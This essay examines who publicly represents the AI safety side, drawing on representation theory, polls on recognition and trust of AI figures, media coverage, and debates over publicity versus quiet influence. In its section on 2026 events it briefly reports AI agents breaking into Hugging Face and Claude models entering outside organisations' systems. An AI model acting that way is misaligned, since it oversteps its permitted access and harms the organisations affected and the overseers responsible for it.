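# Who speaks for AI safety in public debate, and why the field has few recognisable spokespeople

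## The AI safety side and the ways of speaking for it

Since about 2000, a small but growing number of people have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. They include academics, philosophers, donors, street campaigners and many employees of the companies that build the technology. They form the AI safety side of the public debate, a loose camp that wants to slow advanced AI, constrain it or make it provably safer. The camp has no formal membership and has never chosen anyone to speak for it. It has still had spokespeople, in the sense of people whom audiences take to speak for the group, whether or not the group had any say.

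### What the AI safety side believes and wants

The worry starts from how companies make AI. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), train a model on enormous amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet inspect the finished model and tell what it will pursue in a new situation. People can usually notice and correct the mistakes of present systems. They might not be able to correct superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, because it could out-plan anyone trying to switch it off. This is why people talk of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is supposed to prevent this. Many on the AI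 safety side think it lags well behind the models and that competition between labs widens the gap.

People who accept all of that still disagree about what to do. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a global treaty to pause the development of frontier systems. Others have preferred the "inside game" of seeking influence through officials, companies and experts instead of public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes this as the camp's usual method until recently, with advocates taking jobs at the labs, in government and at think tanks, and helping to get testing and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act.

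Two overlapping groups supplied much of the camp's money and ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and its donors paid for much of the field. The rationalist community, centred on the web forum LessWrong, developed many of the arguments. Outsiders have trouble telling these groups apart. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, separates "safetyists", who do the research and call publicly for regulation, from effective altruists, who mostly fund it. But it lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has called for regulation more loudly than almost anyone, under effective altruism. The confusion is understandable because the same people turn up as funders, researchers and company staff. Holden Karnofsky, for instance, founded the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly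 Open Philanthropy), now works at Anthropic, and is married to one of Anthropic's founders.

### The other camps

Researchers in AI ethics stress harms that AI does now, such as biased facial recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance, exploitation of workers, and environmental damage from data centres. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute over a research paper in 2020, is prominent among them. Some also argue that talk of a future superintelligence draws attention away from those harms and from the companies responsible for them. A separate group, which goes by the phrase "AI as a normal technology", rejects both utopian and catastrophic forecasts.

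Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible because they expect it to cure diseases and raise living standards, and they think the fear of extinction is overblown. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made their case in a widely read 2023 essay. Texas Public Radio distinguishes them from a nationalist "tech right" that wants the United States to beat China, though both oppose most regulation. They also have money to spend on politics through Leading the Future, a network of political funding groups that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer. Its backers include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Doomer", the usual insult for people on the AI safety side, comes largely from these camps.

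The populist critics are harder to place. On the right, Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson object to job losses, the political power of technology companies, and AI's possible effects on children and religious life. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders attacks many of the same companies. Bannon and Sanders both spoke at a conference in Washington in September 2026, where, according to Texas Public Radio, they called for different policies. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted to slow development, create a national regulator and cut China off from American AI, which is hard to combine with a treaty.

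Populists and the AI safety side are already allied on paper. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on AI risk for a decade. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

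If engineers solved alignment tomorrow, so that every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the central fear of the AI safety side would mostly go away. But Gebru would be just as troubled by a hiring system that discriminated because its owner did not care, and Bannon would still worry about lost jobs. Sanders has both kinds of concern, since he fights the AI companies over economic power and also warns that their product could threaten humanity's future.

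### Who has stood for AI risk in public

Each person in the table below was, for a time, the one journalists and lawmakers turned to about catastrophe from AI. The dates are approximate, and most of these people kept speaking on the subject after newer spokespeople joined them.

| Period | Person | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2000s | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught theorist; co-founder in 2000 of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; little known outside a circle of online readers |
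| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Oxford philosopher; author of the book *Superintelligence* |
| 2014–15 | Stephen Hawking | World-famous physicist with no research record in AI |
| 2014–15 | Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX; gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 |
| From about 2015 | Stuart Russell | Berkeley professor; co-author of the standard university textbook on AI |
| From 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of deep learning; left Google in 2023; Nobel laureate in physics in 2024 |
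| From 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | Shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton; chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| From 2023 | Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier lab |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, aged 27, with almost no public profile |

Most of them had already made a reputation in physics, business or mainstream computer science, which gave the argument credibility. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were known for the argument itself. Coxon had no reputation, but he had spent three years inside the two best-known labs. He had also read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a schoolboy, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, so an earlier speaker in the table had influenced the latest one.

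### How the subject reached the front pages in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the software platform Hugging Face during a security test. Days later, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its Claude model had got into the systems of three outside organisations after a configuration error gave the models internet access. On September 8 Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a series of posts, accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence at the risk of everyone's lives. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within days Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown, Sanders promised a bill to pause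 development, and President Trump replied that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

It is less clear why this resignation changed the debate when earlier ones had not. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* recalls two earlier departures. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. Neither had a comparable effect. The obvious guess is that timing mattered, because Coxon spoke after a summer of break-ins, to a public that already resented data centre construction. That may well be right, but nobody can separate the effect of the timing from that of the messenger.

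The uproar did not put AI at the top of voters' concerns either. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reproduces figures from the pollster David Shor on how important people rate AI compared with other issues. That rating rose as much in one week as in the whole year before, but AI then ranked 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime.

### Three ways to become a spokesperson

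Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, offers a way to analyse cases like these. He argued that the older view in political theory, in which voters elect a person who then acts in their interest, leaves out most of how representation happens. Trade unions, protest movements and rock stars also claim to stand for people, or others claim it on their behalf, and sometimes these claims succeed. Saward proposed studying the claims themselves, which he divided into five parts. A *maker* puts forward a *subject* as standing for an *object*, and offers this claim to an *audience*. The object is a picture of the people or cause in question, while the fifth part, the *referent*, is the actual people or cause.

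In one of his own examples, someone (the maker) claims that the singer Bono (subject) symbolises the needs of debt-ridden societies (object) to western politicians (audience). Nobody in those societies voted for Bono, but the claim can still succeed if the politicians accept it. It fails if they ignore it. It is always open to challenge, including from the people it describes, who may ask what right anyone else has to speak for them.

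It matters a good deal for the AI safety side who makes someone a spokesperson. A person can claim the role, a group can appoint someone to it, or the press and public can give it to someone who did not ask for it.

John Sherman, an American journalist, claimed the role of spokesperson without anyone's authorisation. In late 2023, after reading about existential risk and becoming frightened, he started a podcast called *For Humanity*. In Saward's terms, Sherman was both the maker and the subject of the claim to represent others, and the podcast's title named the object, humanity. The only test of his claim was whether people listened, and within 18 months the show had more than 150,000 subscribers on YouTube.

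Sherman then became a spokesperson by appointment as well. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, hired him to run its public engagement and called him its "national spokesperson" in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. This gave him real authority, but only to speak for the Center, which could also withdraw it. According to dirk, in *dirk's quick takes*, a thread on an effective altruist forum, the Center dismissed him for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the danger. That account is second-hand, and people in the thread disagreed about whether the Center had given in to a pressure campaign or had done what any organisation in need of allies must do. In June 2026 the Center appointed Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Meta and Robinhood, to head public engagement (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

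Coxon's case shows how the press makes someone a spokesperson. The Hindustan Times profile called him "a face of AI safety" but also reported that he had not been a major player among AI safety advocates. NDTV's *Meet Jacob Coxon, Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Sparked A Debate On AI Safety* gave much the same portrait and credited the Wall Street Journal for his story, so one newspaper's interview shaped coverage elsewhere.

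Coxon himself claimed to speak only for his former colleagues when he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Journalists widened this into a claim to speak for AI safety as a whole. Supporters and critics also called him a whistleblower, a label he rejects because, he says, he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. The label fits Saward's observation that successful claims draw on "ready mades", figures that an audience already knows how to read. The insider who quits and tells all is one of these. Opponents disputed Coxon's claim by describing his resignation as part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies.

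The 2006 article mostly sets aside whether any of these people *ought* to count as a representative. Saward's later answer, in *Making Representations*, is that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. For the AI safety side, it is hard to say which constituency is appropriate. If Coxon speaks for AI researchers, a survey of them could show whether he has their views right, and two Anthropic employees did publicly agree with him straight away. If the constituency is the AI safety side, there is no membership list to consult. Through a podcast, Sherman claimed to speak for humanity, and anyone who warns of extinction is arguably speaking for people not yet born, who can't accept the claim or object to it.

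The three routes also differ in how the role ends. The Center for AI Safety could dismiss Sherman, but nobody can dismiss Coxon, Hinton or Yudkowsky. Someone on the AI safety side who dislikes what one of them says can only announce that he does not speak for the camp. That is also a representative claim, and the person making it has no better mandate.

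## Whom the public and lawmakers know, trust and hear

People who say that AI safety has too few spokespeople may mean that the public cannot name any, that it does not trust the ones it can name, or that journalists and lawmakers seldom call on them. Being well known does not guarantee trust, and neither guarantees airtime. Almost every American knows who Elon Musk is, for example, but more of them dislike him than like him.

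### Recognition

In April 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 US adults for their opinion of several technology executives, with the option to say they were not familiar with the person. It published the results under the headlines *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*. Altman runs OpenAI and Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia.

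| Executive | Not familiar | Neither | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2% | 16% | 34% | 47% |
| Sam Altman | 31% | 24% | 18% | 28% |
| Jensen Huang | 45% | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Dario Amodei | 50% | 24% | 12% | 13% |

By then, Amodei had spent about three years as one of the people journalists turn to about AI risk. Half the country still did not know him, and only a quarter had an opinion of him. His company's product, Claude, was about as well known as he was. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of adults had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. These figures predate the events of September, and more people have probably heard of Amodei since then.

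All four of these men run companies, as does almost everyone else pollsters have asked about by name. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jacob Coxon and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are also missing from the polls of executives.

That leaves a large gap in the argument that there is a shortage of recognisable spokespeople. Hinton might be known to 5% of Americans or to 50%. If it is 50%, the public already has a well-known safety advocate who doesn't run a company, and the problem must be how often he appears or whether people listen to him. If it is 5%, most people who have heard a named person warn about AI have probably heard it from someone who sells it. Nobody knows how many of the people Coxon's posts reached could now name him either, and people often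 remember a warning but forget who made it.

The nearest substitute is a poll by Research!America, a nonprofit that commissions polls about science, which has asked people for a decade whether they can name a living scientist. In its *Can You Name A Living Scientist?* (2026), a quarter of US adults said in January that they could, down from a third a year earlier. Of those who gave a name, 24% named the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, 13% the physician Anthony Fauci and 11% the television presenter Bill Nye. The ten names on the published list include no AI researcher, though a third of the answers fell under "other". Musk and Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, were once publicly associated with AI risk and are on the list at 2% each.

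Tyson's 24% of a quarter of adults is only about 6% of all adults. The equivalent figure is about 1.5% for Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing, and about 0.5% for a name at the bottom of the list. So obscurity is normal for scientists, and AI safety is not obviously worse off than genetics. The question is also much harder than Verasight's, because people have to produce a name from memory. Many people who could not produce Hinton's name might still recognise him, or at least the "godfather of AI" label that newspapers attach to him.

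### Trust

Polls on whether people like or trust particular executives differ so much that the form of the question must account for much of the result. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline on May 2–4, 2026. According to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from the consultancy that published the survey with the pollster, voters viewed all eight executives negatively, with net ratings of −3 for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, −33 for Amodei, −51 for Altman and −66 for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

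Nine days before that survey began, Verasight had finished one in which Amodei's net rating was about −1 and Altman's about −10. Opinion of a man whom half the country doesn't know is unlikely to fall by more than 30 points in nine days. Co/efficient may have counted only people who had an opinion, but that would not fully explain the gap, since recalculating Verasight's figures the same way moves Amodei to about −3 and Altman to about −22.

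The likelier explanation is that the May survey gave undecided people fewer ways out. In April 74% of respondents said either that they did not know Amodei or that they had no view of him one way or the other. If a pollster takes those options away, people have to answer from something else, such as how they feel about AI companies in general. The press release gives neither the wording of the executive ratings nor the share who had no opinion, so this remains a guess. An older poll fits it, though. Tech Oversight's *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025* (2025) offered "not sure" as an answer but no neutral option, and 14% rated Altman favourably, 50% unfavourably and 36% were unsure. That is a net −36, much closer to co/efficient's figure than to Verasight's. (Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, which is a reason to treat its polling with some care.)

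A third poll has the same weakness, more visibly. In August 2026 CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Most respondents distrusted each of the nine executives listed. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that 75% distrusted Amodei, the same share as Google's Sundar Pichai. Only Alex Karp (81%) and Peter Thiel (79%), both of the defence software company Palantir, were distrusted more. Altman did slightly better at 69%, and Nadella did best, with 65% distrusting him and 35% trusting him.

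Nadella's two figures add up to 100, so respondents seem to have had to choose an answer even if they had never heard of him. People might reasonably answer "don't trust" about someone they don't know, which would help explain why Amodei came out behind Zuckerberg and Musk, who are far more famous but have poor ratings elsewhere. It does not explain Nadella's result, since he isn't widely known either. He may benefit from running Microsoft, since co/efficient found that voters view Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google positively by 20 points on average.

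In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group, so people could answer without knowing any of them by name. The answers cannot show whether people trust a company head who warns about AI more than one who doesn't.

The evidence on the companies themselves is more consistent. When co/efficient asked which of eight technology companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none of them or were unsure, and the leader, Google, got 10%. In June Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies have themselves proposed. It found that 43% of adults, and 53% of those under 30, thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Only 9% of all adults thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw equal parts of both, and a third were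 unsure. Asked whether they would trust the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation.

This distrust predates the scandals of 2026. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82% of the voters surveyed that July did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, sponsored the poll. But people who distrust the companies do not necessarily prefer anyone else. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, the technology industry came narrowly first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26% and Congress with 24%. In the co/efficient survey, 83% did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly.

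Anthropic does much better in a ranking that Axios (2026) reported in May, placing 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the United States. In the same month, co/efficient put it among the four companies that voters viewed negatively, by margins of 20 to 42 points. Both results could be right if most of the people who rated its reputation already knew the company. British figures are consistent with this explanation. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of people in the UK have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, but that daily users of AI lean slightly positive (41% to 34%), while 76% of people who never use it are hostile. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

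In a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, including 400 in the United States, academics were the most trusted source of information on AI and chief executives were among the least trusted. Sanchis (2026) drew on the survey in *Perceptions of AI*, a study for the media analysis company CARMA.

But AI scientists are viewed more negatively than other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national panel of US adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists were rated worst because people thought them less prudent, though opinion of them was less politicised. The two studies are compatible, because an academic can be more credible than a chief executive while an AI scientist is less credible than a chemist. Hinton and Bengio are university scientists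 who also helped to invent the technology. Trust in them could depend substantially on whether audiences see them as professors or as makers of AI, and neither study shows which view audiences take.

### Airtime

Journalists give the most space to chief executives, the people audiences trust least. Sanchis examined 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading news outlets in 45 countries and territories. Chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in them. They generated the most positive coverage, while academics were more balanced and often critical.

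That figure covers heads of companies in general, many of whom were in the news because they had linked AI to layoffs or restructuring at their own firms, so it does not mean that the heads of frontier labs supply half of what the public reads about catastrophe. Still, Altman and Musk got more attention than anyone else in the industry, and Amodei's visibility rose sharply. Sanchis attributes that rise to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and the military use of AI. Anthropic had already been talking about safety for years, so if Sanchis is right, the public dispute brought Amodei coverage that the company's warnings alone had not.

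The same study sorted coverage into 16 recurring storylines. The four most common presented AI as a productivity boost, something in need of guardrails, a trusted partner and an arms race. "AI as an existential threat" was among the other 12. Campaigners could reasonably count the call for guardrails as a milder wording of the AI safety side's policy, though it also covers deepfakes, privacy and many other issues unrelated to extinction. The articles end in June, before the summer's break-ins and resignations, so the balance may be quite different now.

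Lawmakers instead choose whom to hear by selecting witnesses for hearings. In the US Congress, a committee's majority party picks most of the witnesses and the minority picks a few, so a witness may be invited to support a bill, embarrass a company or answer questions on a company's behalf. Counts of newspaper quotations are therefore a poor guide to whom Congress hears. William Saunders, for instance, testified at a Senate hearing but received far less public attention than Coxon.

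Committees publish the names of their witnesses, so researchers can sort them fairly easily by employer. But an employer doesn't reliably indicate a witness's views, since a professor may dismiss extinction as a fantasy and a company's head of policy may privately fear it. A count meant to reveal a shortage of safety voices therefore also has to record what each witness said about catastrophic risk.

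### Worry without famous advocates

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, although half the country did not know Amodei in April and no AI researcher appears on the list of well-known scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought development was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

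Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota quoted alongside those numbers, worries most that self-driving trucks will take his job. When he turned to the larger danger, he cited the film *Terminator*. He is only one man, but his answer suggests that people can get the idea of dangerous machines without hearing it from AI safety advocates.

Public worry about AI also predates most of the publicity. In July 2023, only months after Hinton left Google, a poll reported by Axios found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and only 8% wanted to speed it up. Three in four thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

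People worry about losing control of AI as well as about jobs and electricity bills. When Verasight read out a list of dangers in June, 46% said they were very concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control or shut down, and 47% said the same about job losses. Respondents did not have to think of the danger themselves, so the 46% is weaker evidence of concern than it may seem. Support for the usual remedies was higher still, with 89% in favour of making companies publish the results of their safety tests.

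Some evidence, however, suggests that more famous messengers do not automatically make people more hostile to AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in the first days of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. AI became more popular during the same weeks that Coxon, Amodei and others were getting more attention than the AI safety side had ever had. This is compatible with the AP-NORC survey, since someone can use a chatbot every day, like it, and still think its makers should slow down.

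All this weakens the argument that spokespeople are needed to make the public worry. But people do not always prioritise what worries them, and AI was still only in the middle of voters' list of issues after its rise in September. A well-known advocate might still be able to turn general unease into a demand that politicians feel obliged to answer. The messenger may also affect which people are persuaded. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which warnings credited to Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

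### How to find out whether there is a shortage

A single survey that asked the same people the same questions about every figure could replace much of this guesswork. It would need to cover company heads such as Amodei and Altman, scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, people known mainly for warning about AI (Yudkowsky, Soares, Coxon), and opponents such as Marc Andreessen. It would also need to include advocates for other causes as a comparison. If 15% of adults know Hinton, whether that is low depends on how many recognise the leading scientists or campaigners on climate change.

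The pollster would then have to check that people who claim to know a name really do. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* describes a survey of 6,130 people in which 19% said they had heard of effective altruism. After the strictest checks the estimate fell to 2.6%, and the researchers suspected that even this was too high. Researchers at Caltech used another safeguard in a survey of registered voters about technology companies. They included an invented firm called Moros, and only 1.8% claimed to have heard of it. The contrast suggests that people overclaim more when a phrase sounds like something they ought to know. "Jacob Coxon" could be anybody's name, so a survey of people needs both invented names and a follow-up question on what each person is known for.

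Only respondents who pass should be asked about trust, and they should be able to say that they have no view. This would avoid the confusion over Amodei, where nobody can tell dislike from ignorance. A separate sample of congressional staff should answer the same questions, because someone the public has never heard of may be well known on Capitol Hill. A count of news quotations and hearing witnesses over the same months, sorted by employer and by what each person said about catastrophe, would measure airtime.

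If Hinton and Bengio turned out to be about as well known as their counterparts in climate science, and most people who knew of them trusted them, the field would already have spokespeople. Any shortage would then come from how rarely editors and committees call on them. If almost nobody outside the companies was widely recognised, while advocates for comparable causes were, the field would have a real shortage of spokespeople, and lack of recognition would be its first cause.

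## The case for quiet influence over public voices

Some people in AI safety would not consider the shortage of spokespeople a failure. For much of the field's history, many of its members expected publicity to do more harm than good and preferred to influence decision-makers quietly. On this view, the field has few famous voices because it did not want them, and it was right not to. The explanation and the judgement are separate claims, and either could be true without the other.

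### The fidelity model

Part of the reluctance came from effective altruism's experience with newspapers. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Kerry Vaughan (2017) compared the spread of ideas to the game of Telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person. He judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how much nuance it allows, whether the setting helps people change their minds, and whether the speaker gets feedback and can adjust. A political argument on Twitter fails all four tests, while a long private conversation does well.

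His example was "earning to give", the advice that some people should take well-paid jobs in order to donate. Philosophers had defended it with many qualifications, but the press turned it into headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre then moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts and conferences.

Vaughan argued that a garbled message can be worse than none, drawing on Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose work on the subject includes *How valuable is movement growth?*. Cotton-Barratt separated how much people know about an idea from how favourably they feel towards it. In this model, publicity that raises awareness but not favourability can win some converts quickly but shrink the number who might ever join. Applied to AI, this is an argument against almost any spokesperson, since spokespeople work mostly through short interviews and posts.

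### The arguments against publicity

Before ChatGPT existed, a LessWrong user who wanted to interest a favourite streamer in AI safety asked whether there was "a public face for AI safety that we can promote". The replies, in *Why is increasing public awareness of AI safety not a priority?*, contain most of the arguments for staying quiet.

One commenter pointed out that nobody can reverse an increase in awareness. A failed research project wastes a grant, but a public that has written off AI risk as a crank's obsession may not listen again. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about such risks, replied that publicity had already been tried. Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Russell had all sought it, and there were at least a dozen books and several talks with millions of views. Yet a typical news outlet still ran perhaps a few articles a year on the subject.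 One book or article convinces too few people to do lasting damage, so there is room to experiment. (By the same reasoning, one spokesperson will not achieve much without a lot of time and money.)

That reply looks weaker after Coxon's posts, but nobody in the field planned his resignation, and a policy of restraint would not have prevented it.

The harm also depends on how the message is garbled. Vaughan later allowed that some misunderstandings matter much less than others. The usual misunderstanding about AI is the killer robot of the *Terminator* films. In a later LessWrong thread, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a commenter argued that people who picture the films are already closer to the truth than most, and that experts avoid the comparison out of condescension. This seems right if the aim is to persuade people that companies should not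 build machines they can't control, but the comparison doesn't help anyone who wants support for a particular testing regime.

One complaint about public pressure is that it is blunt. A demand to slow AI down doesn't specify what to slow, where or how, and if the useful policy is narrow, public pressure is unlikely to push politicians towards it. The natural answer is for the public to give politicians a reason to act and for specialists to write the policy. A House of Commons committee did some of that specialist work in November 2026, when it listed ten specific gaps in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The gaps included the lack of any legal power to access models and of any duty to report near misses.

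Another commenter in the original thread noted that the Obama administration did well at reducing mercury, mostly out of public view, and badly at reducing carbon dioxide, which everyone was arguing about. The commenter concluded that fame had turned carbon dioxide into a partisan fight in which people on both sides stopped thinking clearly. A critic replied that this had the causation backwards, because carbon dioxide became famous when people realised that cutting it would cost almost everyone something. The commenter answered that mercury filters cost electric utilities money too. But the filters affected far less of the economy than cutting carbon dioxide would.

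AI resembles mercury because a few companies do most of the dangerous work, and carbon dioxide because enormous sums depend on it. The industry money behind Leading the Future suggests that companies would have fought regulation however quietly the safety side behaved. Publicity also once produced a law on carbon dioxide. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a comparison of British campaigns, lgonza (2026) recounts how Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and in 2008 Parliament passed the world's first binding national climate law. The party fight in Britain came after the law, as Conservative MPs began to organise against net zero policies only in 2021.

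The American evidence is less encouraging. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But the same Congress had struggled to agree on much milder rules, so the bill's poor prospects are weak evidence that publicity made things worse.

Another fear is that publicity draws people into building AI. One commenter imagined recruiting the games programmer John Carmack to work on safety, only for him to start a company building artificial general intelligence a few years later. Carmack was by then doing roughly that. But another participant found that Sam Altman had tried to recruit Carmack to OpenAI when Carmack knew little about machine learning, so a private approach from a lab, rather than publicity, drew him in.

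OpenAI is a better example, since Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found it. But this counts at least as heavily against quiet influence. People who can start an AI company are rich, gifted or well connected, and the inside game tries to reach them, while public campaigns mostly reach people who will never found a lab.

The last objection in the thread was about funding. Suppose 20 people in the field can tell a promising research proposal from a useless one, and together they have time to read 200 applications. If they receive 200, of which 20 are promising, they can find all 20. If publicity brings in 2,000, of which 40 are promising, they would find only about four by reading 200 at random. Training more evaluators is slow. This is a serious worry if the bottleneck is research, as most of the field then believed, but it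 matters much less if the bottleneck is law, because passing laws doesn't depend on reviewing grant applications.

### The complaint of 2023

ChatGPT made AI a topic of public debate within months. By the middle of 2023, a long-time LessWrong reader was asking why the field had no media training, plain-language material or political contacts ready. The replies in the "unprepared" thread are some of the better evidence on whether the field had deliberately stayed quiet.

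One reply recalled that people around LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had resisted anything like a marketing push because they feared it would create a mass movement whose members could not take part in careful discussion. Another described a 2022 contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk. Many on LessWrong thought it too political, and the row discouraged others from attempting advocacy.

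Other replies suggest that much of the silence had more ordinary causes, namely a lack of staff and a forecast that turned out wrong. A former staff member of Bostrom's institute in Oxford recalled that in about 2019 colleagues foresaw a damaging quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. There were practical proposals for preventing it, but nobody had time to carry them out. Dozens of topics each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's hours. Others had expected a brilliant programmer to build general AI in a basement, in which case public opinion would hardly matter.

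Several people rejected the complaint. They said extinction risk had become a semi-respectable worry among leading researchers and the British government was spending millions on safety, and they credited both to twenty years of groundwork. A commenter in Washington described a network of people who held ordinary think tank and government jobs and were barely visible online, and cited restrictions on China's supply of AI chips as a success. The commenter thought these people put the chance of extinction at 0.5–10%, compared with 30% or more among people around LessWrong. Those with influence may therefore have been asking for less than the most worried people wanted.

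A researcher at an industry lab wrote that he had expected public discussion to deteriorate once the subject went mainstream, so he had concentrated on advising people who make important decisions. He thought this had gone fairly well, but admitted that outsiders would see little evidence of it. Quiet influence generally has this problem, because nobody else can check whether it works. He was surprised by how suddenly opinion moved, and wished the field had prepared some much larger requests. Others had already drawn a different lesson that spring, when *Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage* urged the field to get as much attention as it could while public interest lasted.

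### Leicht's case against a movement

By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish their book, AI safety could no longer stay obscure. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, posted two weeks before the book came out, Anton Leicht specifically criticised the plan to recruit a popular movement and use it to pressure politicians.

He argued that movements hold together around fixed demands, and that members see changes to those demands as betrayal. But AI policy demands have to change as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be campaigning for something unworkable. The Brexit campaign had one large, fixed goal, whereas the AI safety side had mostly been asking for transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which do not draw crowds to protests. Its members also could not tell whether they were winning, because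 nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by comparison, can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits.

Leicht expected such a movement to drift towards grievances people already feel strongly, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that look like AI regulation but do nothing to prevent catastrophe. This is a good argument against the idea that the public can supply the pressure and leave the details to experts.

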